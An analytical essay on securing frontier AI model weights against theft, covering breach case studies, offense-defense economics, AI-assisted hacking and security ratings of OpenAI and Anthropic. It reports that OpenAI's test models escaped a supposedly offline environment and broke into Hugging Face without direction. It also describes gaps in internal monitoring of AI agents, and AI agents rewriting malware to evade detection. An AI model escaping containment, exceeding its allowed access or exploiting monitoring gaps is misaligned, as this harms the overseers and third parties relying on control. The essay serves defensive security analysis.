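In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from an offline store of cryptocurrency at the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve transfers from it. The FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves compromised a developer at Bybit's wallet supplier, got into the supplier's cloud account, altered its software and waited for Bybit's staff to approve what looked like a routine transfer. The preparation took about two and a half weeks, and Bybit discovered the theft only after the money was gone.

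Several people had to approve the transfer, but they all relied on the same tampered software, which is the shared blind spot from the earlier calculation. AI developers who require a second person to approve access to weights should make sure that person sees the request through a separate system. Bybit's loss was also hard to reverse, like a theft of weights, because nobody could simply cancel the transfer.

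### Spy agencies that lost their own tools

The agencies that understand intrusion best have lost some of their most closely guarded files. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The public still doesn't know how the group got them. In 2017, other attackers reused one of the tools in WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks that did billions of dollars of damage.

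The CIA's loss is better understood. Joshua Schulte, a programmer at the agency, copied a large collection of its hacking tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing material from it in March 2017. A jury convicted him in 2022. Because he already had access, the theft took only two stages, copying the data and getting it out.

A CIA task force estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, so the size of the data didn't stop him. The system had poor monitoring, staff shared administrators' passwords, and the agency discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if a state had taken the tools and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

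These cases are strong evidence that a secretive organisation with a large budget can still fail to protect its secrets, but weaker evidence that protection is impossible, because the CIA had neglected fairly basic precautions. An AI developer's system would be harder to steal from than the CIA's was if it had good controls on copying and logged every read.

### Secrets that seem to have held

Some valuable secrets have apparently never been stolen. Since 2010, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, has held a cryptographic key used to authenticate the top level of that system, and no theft of the key has come to light. ICANN keeps it in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded American sites. Staff normally use it about four times a year, at ceremonies that require several trusted outsiders.

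ICANN's arrangement resembles the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose, but its key is far easier to protect than a model's weights. The key is small, and a device needs to use it for only a few hours a year, whereas a popular model's weights are in constant use. ICANN's record shows that a rarely used secret can be protected for a long time, which is encouraging for an unreleased model in storage but less so for one serving customers.

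Even an apparently good record can be wrong. During the Second World War, German investigators concluded more than once that their Enigma cipher was secure while Britain was reading the messages. Britain hid its success from Germany throughout the war and from the public until 1974, but John Cairncross, who worked at Britain's codebreaking centre, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union.

Successful defence is hard to see for a similar reason. A company that stops a spy early may tell nobody, because publicity would reveal how it detects intruders and might alarm its customers. The spy won't announce the failure either. A list of famous intrusions therefore omits failed attempts, which makes states look more successful than they are. It also omits thefts that nobody noticed, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

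### What intruders have taken from AI companies

The publicly known cases at AI companies involve know-how, access to models, and passwords or keys, but not weights. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The *New York Times*, which revealed this in July 2024, reported that the intruder hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the FBI or the public, because it believed the intruder was a private individual and had taken no customer information.

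The intruder needed only about two stages to obtain know-how: getting into the messaging system and reading the discussions. The weights were behind further barriers, but the intruder may never have tried to pass them, so the case is weak evidence of how strong those barriers were.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, also had a short path to the files he stole. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account, while involved with two Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 Google noticed a later upload and questioned him, and he said he had deleted the files. Google discovered the earlier copying after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of one of the Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

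Ding's access let him skip most of the kill chain, and the warning came after he had taken the documents. A company can restrict access to a weight file more tightly than access to documents, though.

### Contractors with a key to Claude

In April 2026 an outsider warned Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. The route had been open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. The contractors took no weights or customer data and didn't breach the company's core networks.

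Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. That is an excellent response time, but Schwartau's measure of exposure also includes the weeks before the tip. The company needed to detect the access sooner, since an even faster response would have changed almost nothing.

Press reports from the same month probably describe the same incident. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) says that a small group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, using ordinary, well-known methods. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic had no evidence that the group had got beyond a vendor's system. Before the intrusion, Fortune (2026) had learned of the model through a separate security lapse at Anthropic.

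Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners, but one weak supplier was enough to defeat that restriction, which supports the defender's dilemma for access to a model. The contractors' key let them use the model but not copy its weights, so for weights the incident supports the intruder's dilemma.

A more capable adversary might have exploited the same suppliers more effectively. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, and the suppliers, not Anthropic, vetted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these suppliers before April 2026. That person would still have had to get from the supplier's platform to the servers that hold the weights. The contractors' case doesn't show how hard that would be, because they apparently didn't try.

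### Thirty AI companies in four days

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who set out to reach a restricted model. The attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal or possibly a small group, had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial companies. They tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's keys to several companies' models. A second campaign used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

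The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. All of them failed, and Anthropic's own systems were not breached. The stolen keys belonged to customers and came from their systems.

This was a failure by an attacker who could choose among many targets and try again with little effort, which is the situation the defender's dilemma describes. But it isn't strong evidence of good security. If each of 12 independent attempts had a 5% chance of working, all 12 would fail 54% of the time. The attacker also spent only a few days on 30 companies, whereas a standard state operation, on RAND's scale, has 100 people and a year. Anthropic is also describing an attack on itself, so it has an obvious interest in how the account is received.

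The attacker in this campaign never got the restricted model but did get working keys from a supplier, and could use them to continue the attacks at the victims' expense. A developer's weakest link can therefore be a company that has no copy of its weights.

### An intrusion that started inside a developer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI models in an environment that was supposed to be offline, but the models got out, reached the internet and used a zero-day to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that no employee had directed the models to do this and that OpenAI didn't know for several days.

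They had to complete at least three stages, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't stop them at any stage. Hugging Face's business is built largely on sharing models openly, so breaking into it is not like breaking into a store of secret weights. What happened at OpenAI is more worrying for weight security, because RAND's top level relies on networks with no outside connection, and an environment that staff believed to be offline had one. A developer that depends on isolation has to keep testing it, since a forgotten connection could let weights be stolen as well as let a model escape.

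### No publicly confirmed theft of weights

Bengio and colleagues had found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents described here is one. The contractors used a model without getting its weights, the criminal got keys, and OpenAI's models broke into another company. The security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 are evidence only that a theft is possible.

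The lack of any known theft of a leading model's weights is more reassuring if such thefts usually become public. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that a state has already stolen such weights. If nine in ten thefts would have become public by now, the lack of a known case should lower that estimate to 9%. If only a quarter would have become public, the estimate should fall to just 43%. The thefts of the Microsoft key and the CIA's tools suggest that the lower rate of disclosure is quite possible, because one was discovered when the key was used and the other when the tools were published. A state could run stolen weights in private, without publishing them or using them in a way outsiders would notice.

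The cases support different arguments, and some support both:

| Case | Main stages | What exposed it | Exposed before the loss? | Which argument it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | At least 6 | An alert about an employee's second phone | No | Both: one sign exposed it, but too late |
| Microsoft signing key | At least 4 | A customer's custom rule | No, and losses continued for days | Mostly the defender's dilemma |
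| Salt Typhoon | At least 3 | Traces on government networks | No | Defender's dilemma, though T-Mobile's experience supports the reverse |
| Volt Typhoon | At least 3 | Investigations by government and industry | Yes, before any known sabotage | Both: long undetected, but exposed before the main harm |
| MITRE | 4 | Its own staff | No for research data, but the main network held | Both |
| Bybit | 4 | The missing money | No | Defender's dilemma |
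| NSA tools | Unknown | Publication | No | Defender's dilemma |
| CIA tools | 2 | Publication | No | Defender's dilemma, for an insider |
| OpenAI's forum | About 2 | Not public | No | Defender's dilemma for know-how |
| Linwei Ding | 2 | A later upload and a presentation in Beijing | No | Defender's dilemma, for an insider |
| Contractors with access to Claude | 2 | An outside tip | No for access; they took no weights | Defender's dilemma for access only |
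| Criminal seeking unreleased Claude | Never completed | Anthropic's investigators | Yes for the model, no for a vendor's keys | Intruder's dilemma, weakly |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | At least 3 | Not noticed at OpenAI for several days | No | Defender's dilemma |

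## Whether attack is cheaper than defence, and what AI does to the price

The defender's dilemma is the logical claim that an attacker needs only one success. People often combine it with the economic claim that attacking costs less than defending, but either can be true without the other. For example, a lottery player needs only one winning ticket, but buying tickets until one wins usually costs more than the prize.

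The price of a campaign limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose a campaign against an AI developer costs $10 million, the ceiling for RAND's OC4 class, and has a 5% chance of obtaining the weights. A state that keeps trying will need 20 campaigns on average, so a theft will cost it about $200 million. If AI cuts the price of a campaign to $1 million without changing its chance of success, a theft will cost about $20 million, which many more attackers can afford.

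### What Stuxnet cost

The best-known attempt to compare the costs of attack and defence is Rebecca Slayton's (2017) study of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she concluded that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the programme by less than three months.

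Stuxnet's main expense was intelligence. To damage the centrifuges without anyone noticing, the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers ran them, and they needed human spies because much of that knowledge wasn't on any computer. Slayton considers breaking into information systems easy and fairly cheap by comparison. Stealing weights is that kind of operation, so her Stuxnet result isn't evidence that it would be expensive.

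Two of her other points apply better. She argues that poor management has caused most failures of cyber defence. Complicated systems favour the attacker because they contain more flaws than the defender can find. But a well-run organisation can check its software before using it, scan it continually and install updates promptly. It also has complete access to its own systems, while an attacker sees only parts of them. Management also explains much of the difference between the two organisations that CISA tested at the same time.

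She also argues that costs mean little without benefits. Her measure of the balance compares two quantities:

- the benefit of the attack minus its cost
- the benefit of the defence minus its cost

Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* includes the value of an operation to each side in any measurement of the balance. For Stuxnet, the perceived benefits were probably about a hundred times the costs on both sides, so neither government is likely to have worried much about which was spending more. Likewise, a developer would not be safe just because defence was cheaper than attack. A state that values a frontier model at $10 billion would pay $200 million to steal it, even if the developer had spent only $50 million on defence.

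Brandon Valeriano, reviewing the article for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, also thought the payoff mattered more than the cost. He noted that Iran's security measures were rather cheap, since the plant was hardened and cut off from outside networks. Cheap isolation can force an attacker into an enormous operation, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep weights on an isolated network. But isolation may not be enough, since the attackers paid for that operation and got in.

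Stuxnet is only one case, and the governments behind it have never published their costs. Slayton herself argues that analysts can assess the balance between attack and defence only for a particular operation between particular adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole.

### Deception by both sides

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay raised a different objection in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015). They argued that people mistake the ease of deception on the internet for the ease of attack. An intruder succeeds by posing as someone else, such as an employee or a software supplier. The intruder then depends on that disguise, and has to be more cautious to preserve it when the target is more complicated.

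Defenders can deceive too. In a later book, reviewed in Lawfare, Lindsay argues that any advantage technology gives to spies is also available to the people who hunt them. Under the egress limit used earlier, a thief could spend 23 days copying a decoy weight file as large as the real one.

Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is about how defenders could use deception, but few of them use it much. Deception also works badly against insiders who know which file is real. The argument is stronger for sabotage than for theft, because a saboteur eventually has to do something the victim will notice, whereas a spy who only wants to copy something can be patient and quiet.

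### What happens when both sides spend more

The balance between attacker and defender may change even if both double their spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as effective.

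They built a simple model of the search for zero-days. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*. The attacker's expected number of usable zero-days is the number the attacker found, multiplied by the share the defender missed:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table below shows the results for a system with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number of them. The last column is an addition to their model.

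| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Chance of having at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 9 | over 99% |
| 50 | 25 | over 99% |
| 90 | 9 | over 99% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

The middle column rises and then falls. More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who has fewer flaws left to fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

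The last column is much less comforting for the defender. When one flaw is enough, the attacker remains almost certain to have one until the defender has found every flaw. This holds even if costs shift a long way in the defender's favour.

Defenders are in a better position when protecting weights, for two reasons. First, a developer may be able to find every flaw in the program that guards the weights if that program is small, as Anderson suggested. Second, the weights can be placed behind several barriers. If a thief needs a separate zero-day for each of four barriers, and has a 50% chance of holding one for any given barrier, the chance of holding all four is about 6%. With the eight layers that RAND calls for at SL5, it is 0.4%. These figures assume that the barriers' flaws are unrelated, which would be wrong if the barriers shared the same operating system or chip.

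The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that finding a flaw means fixing it, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort. It covers only software flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and similar attacks to future work.

Phishing may behave more like another of their examples, missiles fired at a warship, where the number that get through keeps growing as both sides fire more because the defender can't fill the sky with interceptors. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 deceptive emails, and each has to pass two independent checks that each catch 90%. Ten get through. If the attacker sends 10,000 and the defender does ten times as much checking, 100 get through. To get back to ten, the defender has to add a third check to every email, which takes 15 times the original checking to handle ten times the emails.

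*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviewed this literature and found that scholars tend to think cyberspace favours attackers but have reached no consensus. The paper examined only which way AI might shift the balance, without trying to settle which side has the advantage.

### Cheaper labour for attackers

Slayton found that both the attackers and the defenders in Stuxnet spent far more on skilled labour than on technology. AI agents now do much of that kind of work.

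In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic reported that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. It wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and everyone else. If AI did 90% of the work in one of RAND's 100-person OC4 operations, a ten-person OC3 gang could run it. RAND's classes therefore probably now understate what small groups can do, though such a gang would still lack a state's other advantages, such as legal protection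 and intercepted communications.

The Anthropic cases affect all three of the quantities that decide whether a theft succeeds.

Attackers are more likely to get in if they find more flaws. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation, run partly by Chinese undergraduates, in which AI agents searched the software of network devices around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. At that pace, the operation would produce over 140 a year. By comparison, Google's researchers counted only 90 zero-days that attackers used anywhere in 2025. Some of the 140 would turn out to be useless, but all of them would come from one small group.

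Attackers are less likely to be detected if they can replace their tools cheaply. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. This undermines Lockheed Martin's argument that intruders have to reuse their tools because new ones cost too much. An attacker like the one in March 2009 could now change the installer and the backdoor between emails as easily as the subject line. Detection based on behaviour is less affected, because the group still had to steal data, move around networks and keep its access.

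Faster intrusions leave defenders less time to respond. One breach of a software company took only hours from first access to bulk theft. In another breach, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In the earlier ten-stage example, with a 20% chance of detection per stage, a three-hour intrusion always succeeds against a team that needs three hours to respond. Responding in 90 minutes would cut the chance of theft to 33%, and responding in 20 minutes would cut it to 13%.

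But AI doesn't make a network connection faster. Under the same egress limit, a thief who takes over everything in three hours still needs 23 days to copy the weights, or about 35 hours after compressing them 16-fold. Egress limits therefore matter more as the rest of the intrusion speeds up. Without them, the size of the weights is a weak obstacle. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals took more than a terabyte from a technology provider.

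Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, and it sees only attackers who use its models. It also reports that none of the hackers used its Mythos-class models. This is reassuring about Anthropic's safeguards, but worrying because the attackers achieved their results with weaker AI. In April 2026, OpenAI's national security policy chief, Sasha Baker, similarly said that even mid-tier models give attackers a meaningful advantage, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

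### Mythos and the classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

If that were literally true, it would be close to decisive evidence for the defender's dilemma, because classified networks are among the best protected anywhere. But the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports a weaker version from an unnamed US official. The official said that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours in a joint test with the intelligence agencies, but this doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

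Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist* spread the quotation, also warned against taking it literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

Security specialists raised two further doubts in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). Jake Williams pointed out that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. Adrian Sanabria said he had seen no evidence that Mythos could find significant flaws without an expert directing it.

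Williams's doubt still holds. The test is evidence about what happens after an intruder gets inside, as is the part of CISA's water test in which staff let the testers in. A developer that kept its weights on an isolated network would benefit from the same barrier, but the servers that answer customers' questions can't be isolated.

Sanabria's doubt now looks misplaced. A month after he expressed it, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. Those were a different company's models, but the break-in shows that an expert no longer has to run the attack.

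Mythos most likely found serious weaknesses very quickly in networks that skilled people had protected for years. For a developer, this means assuming that an intruder with a similar model would get through most internal barriers that nobody has first tested with such a model. Aaron Turner, another of the specialists IANS consulted, recommended extreme isolation for systems that their owners can't update as fast as AI can find ways to attack them.

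### Finding the flaws first

The same ability lets defenders fix flaws before anyone uses them. Mozilla fixed more than 400 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 with help from Mythos, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Anthropic said about 50 companies had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

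These figures don't measure how much harder it has become to break in. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the result depends on the share of flaws the defender has found, and nobody knows the total. Fixing 400 such bugs in Firefox removed most of them if there were 500, but if there were 50,000 it removed only 0.8%, which would make little difference to an attacker.

A developer can estimate what share of the flaws in its own software its AI has found by comparing the AI's search with an independent one. If a red team finds 50 flaws in the code that guards the weights, and the AI had already found 40 of them, the AI has probably found about 80% of the total. This estimate will be too high if both searches tend to find the same easy flaws.

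Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Verizon's figures put the median time for a complete fix at 43 days, and a tenfold increase in discoveries could lengthen the queue. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "Defense Factory", an automated operation that continuously finds, confirms and fixes flaws. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking a publicly available model to assess his personal website. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the course of an hour. Repairs will take longer at a company, which has to avoid disrupting customers, but AI clearly shortens this part of the work too.

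Brockman expects further gains from training models to write more secure code and from mathematical proofs that software is secure. Proofs would help most with the small programs around the weights, because a developer could realistically prove everything that matters about them. Proofs would also get closer to the bottom row of the table, where the attacker has nothing left to find, than any amount of searching for flaws.

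### Detection and response at machine speed

Brockman writes that AI assesses almost all of OpenAI's security alerts before a person sees them. This addresses one of the defender's worst problems, which is having more alarms than staff can investigate. In the earlier example, staff who could investigate only 100 of about 10,000 daily alarms would probably miss all 18 true ones. If an AI system reads every alarm and ranks even one of those 18 among the 100 most suspicious, a person will look at it.

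An attacker can prepare for a monitoring system that is sold commercially. The Russian group tested its malware against known security products before using it, and a state could rehearse a whole intrusion against a copy of a victim's monitoring software. It can't rehearse against a monitor it can't obtain, so an AI developer could use an unreleased model to watch over its weights, an advantage that almost no other organisation has.

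Response is harder to automate. OpenAI is connecting its alerts to limited automatic responses but keeps people responsible for the decisions with the biggest effects. An automatic system that shut down a popular service at every false alarm would do a lot of damage. But shutting down the servers that hold the weights is also one of these decisions, and waiting for a person to make it could take up most of a three-hour intrusion.

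A developer can avoid much of this conflict by automating the responses that do the least harm when they are wrong. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to send hundreds of gigabytes out of the network that holds the weights, so automatically pausing such transfers would rarely inconvenience anyone and would give staff time to decide whether to shut anything down.

### The defender's window

OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary advantage, a "defender's window" in which they can use better tools to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers catch up. Brockman says that earlier in 2026 the company began releasing its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders. Other companies have since released open-weight models whose abilities are only a few months behind.

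In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI calls the lead temporary and says such AI will almost certainly become available worldwide. It has also announced $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for organisations such as local governments, community banks and the volunteers who maintain free software. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends, so it has a commercial reason to urge quick action, but its evidence about open-weight models doesn't depend on that motive.

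The window may be narrower than OpenAI suggests. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and Anthropic responded by disabling them for everyone. More than 100 security specialists asked the government to reverse the order. They wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones. If they are right, attackers already have some of the capability that the window is supposed to deny them. The order also shows that defenders can suddenly lose access to the best models, whereas an attacker can keep using an open-weight model stored on a private disk.

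How much a lead helps defenders depends mostly on how it compares with the time repairs take. If defenders get a tool four months before attackers and a typical fix takes 43 days, they can find a flaw as late as about day 77 and still have an even chance of fixing it before attackers get the tool. A developer that needs only a week for a fix could keep searching for nearly the whole four months.

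### Equal models, or a lead for the developer

If the attacker and the developer have equally good models, AI helps the developer where the developer can check everything and helps the attacker elsewhere.

| | Equal models | The developer's model is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the company | Attacker gains, because there are too many people, suppliers and programs to check | Developer gains somewhat, but people and suppliers remain weak points |
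| Getting through the software around the weights | Developer gains if the software is small and fixes are fast | Developer gains a lot |
| Avoiding detection | Attacker gains against known signs of malware, less against rules about who reads the file | Developer gains, especially with a monitor nobody else has |
| Finishing before the response | Attacker gains unless machines can respond without waiting for a person | The same, because a better model doesn't help while it waits for approval |

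Equal models also favour the developer because, as Garfinkel and Dafoe point out, two sides using automated tools may find more of the same flaws than two sides relying on people. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws and the discoveries are unrelated, the attacker has 25 zero-days, flaws the developer has missed. If both use similar models and 45 of the attacker's 50 flaws are also on the developer's list, the attacker has only five. The developer can also run its model on the original source code before the software goes into use, whereas an outsider usually has less to work with and starts later.

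The number of zero-days an attacker holds depends heavily on which side finds more flaws. If the developer finds 90 of 100 flaws and the attacker finds 50, the attacker has five zero-days even when the discoveries are unrelated. If the attacker finds 90 and the developer 50, the attacker has 45. Frontier developers are the organisations most likely to be ahead, since they can use their best models months before anyone else. Most other targets of state espionage have to defend themselves with tools their attackers can also buy.

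A developer's lead in AI doesn't protect it from every threat. A better model won't stop an employee from taking a bribe or find a change that a state has made inside a chip. The developer's AI agents can also act as insiders, because they have legitimate access that they may misuse or an intruder may take over. A state may secretly have capable models of its own.

The developer's lead also depends on keeping the weights secure. Anyone who stole its best model would have the tool that put the developer ahead, and could use it to look for a way to steal the next one.

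## How secure leading AI developers are, and what stopping a state would take

A developer can use its best models to strengthen its security, but OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be well short of the levels RAND associates with stopping a state.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on assessments of both companies against RAND's five-level scale. Two people familiar with the matter put the companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal. A company at that level should be able to keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled government hackers.

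Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3." Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on cybersecurity didn't match what they say about the risks of AI, and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Mehta in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

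These ratings are weaker evidence than a published audit would be. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because an outside assessor can overlook weaknesses as easily as good defences that a company keeps secret.

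The objection also does not change the main point, because Anthropic itself says that its protections are not good enough to stop capable states. The company and its critics disagree about how close it is to SL3, but they agree that it has not reached SL4.

Others have reached similar conclusions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them at SL2 to SL3. But outsiders probably rely on much of the same public information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent inspections would be.

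In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. A break-in by three people is a bad sign, because RAND's SL3 standard should withstand a gang of ten with months to work and a million dollars. But SL3 is a standard for protecting weights, and getting into a company is much easier than getting its weights, so the break-in alone doesn't show that OpenAI falls below SL3.

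On 2 December, the same week as the ratings, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects much of the world's data. US authorities also said that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). But a state that stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to repeat it, and could then read encrypted messages it had already collected. That prospect gives intelligence services that once used routine OC4 operations against AI developers a reason to consider an OC5 operation.

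### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic calls its standard for protecting its more capable models AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The name is confusingly close to RAND's SL3, but the two standards are separate. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 should protect weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded:

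- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders"

The last exclusion is broader than it sounds. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition has no skill requirement, so it would cover an engineer who can request access but has no training in espionage.

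RAND's SL3, by contrast, should stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which fits the rating that the *Financial Times* reported. Anthropic still has some defence against attackers that ASL-3 leaves out. Its rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights would hinder many insiders.

The standard is less clear about states that aren't specifically targeting Anthropic. One passage excludes only state programmes that specifically target the company. Another describes the protections as covering non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, which seems to leave out all states. The difference could matter for an operation like SolarWinds, in which Russian intelligence compromised thousands of organisations and then picked the ones it wanted.

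Anthropic has tried to align its security programme with established standards such as ISO 27001, and has extended them to cover risks to weights. These standards help check that a company manages its security properly, but a certificate is not evidence that the company could keep a state out, because auditors don't spend a year trying to break in, as a state might.

The August 2026 Risk Report kept much the same exclusions, according to rud.is. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop the attackers it had excluded. Faisal adds that the company is investing heavily to be able to stop them.

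Anthropic also expects the task to get harder. Besides the growing number of suppliers and the stronger motive for theft, it expects AI to improve faster than defences mature, which would put more sophisticated attacks within reach of more people. In the earlier calculation, these changes all increase what a state can expect to gain from attempting a theft. Better models raise the value of the weights, defences against distillation leave fewer substitutes, and AI makes attempts cheaper and more likely to work. Of these factors, the developer has most control over the chance that an attempt works.

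Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents also has gaps, which matter for weights because an agent can have an insider's access. According to the August report, automated monitors check all internal AI activity afterwards for some of the most common uses, but only 0.2% of the traffic in one large category. If the monitors sample at random, an agent that made 100 suspicious requests in that category would have an 18% chance of having any of them checked. The monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August.

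### The 2025 change on insiders

Anthropic had promised slightly more before May 2025. The version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) shows that the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, in what it called a minor revision, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. That same month, it announced that it had activated ASL-3 for its newest model.

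The change became important in a dispute about cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the online critique of the company's reliance on other companies' data centres, makes an argument with three steps:

1. Weights are at most as secure as the companies whose computers hold them.
2. Anthropic had committed to withstand corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for those at its cloud providers.
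3. Such a team would probably succeed, because its own company controls the machines.

So, the critique concludes, Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied briefly that the May change dealt with the concern. The critic took this to mean that Anthropic counts a cloud company's employees as insiders and its executives as sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer covers a theft organised by those executives.

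Another Anthropic employee, who stressed that the judgement belonged to others, thought the standard does cover a cloud company's staff who can physically reach the machines but have no permission to use the weights. The employee also thought Anthropic is highly protected against them, and pointed out that it would still treat a theft by an attacker the standard excludes as a security incident.

Participants disagreed about how likely such a theft was. One guessed a 50% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a team capable of it, but only about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. At 6% a year, the chance of at least one attempt in two years would be about 12%. Another thought it absurd that Microsoft would send an authorised team of spies into a data centre to steal a competitor's weights.

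The sceptic is probably right about Microsoft, which would be risking an enormous business to get one model. But a foreign state wouldn't need the support of a cloud company's executives. It could bribe or threaten an administrator, or get its own agent hired. The May change explicitly excludes insiders whom a state has compromised. So whoever is right about the commitment, the first step of the critique still applies to the attackers who matter most here.

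It is hard to tell whether the change made the weights less safe. When Anthropic changed what it promised, outsiders lost a standard they could hold it to, but nothing in the published record shows that it removed a defence.

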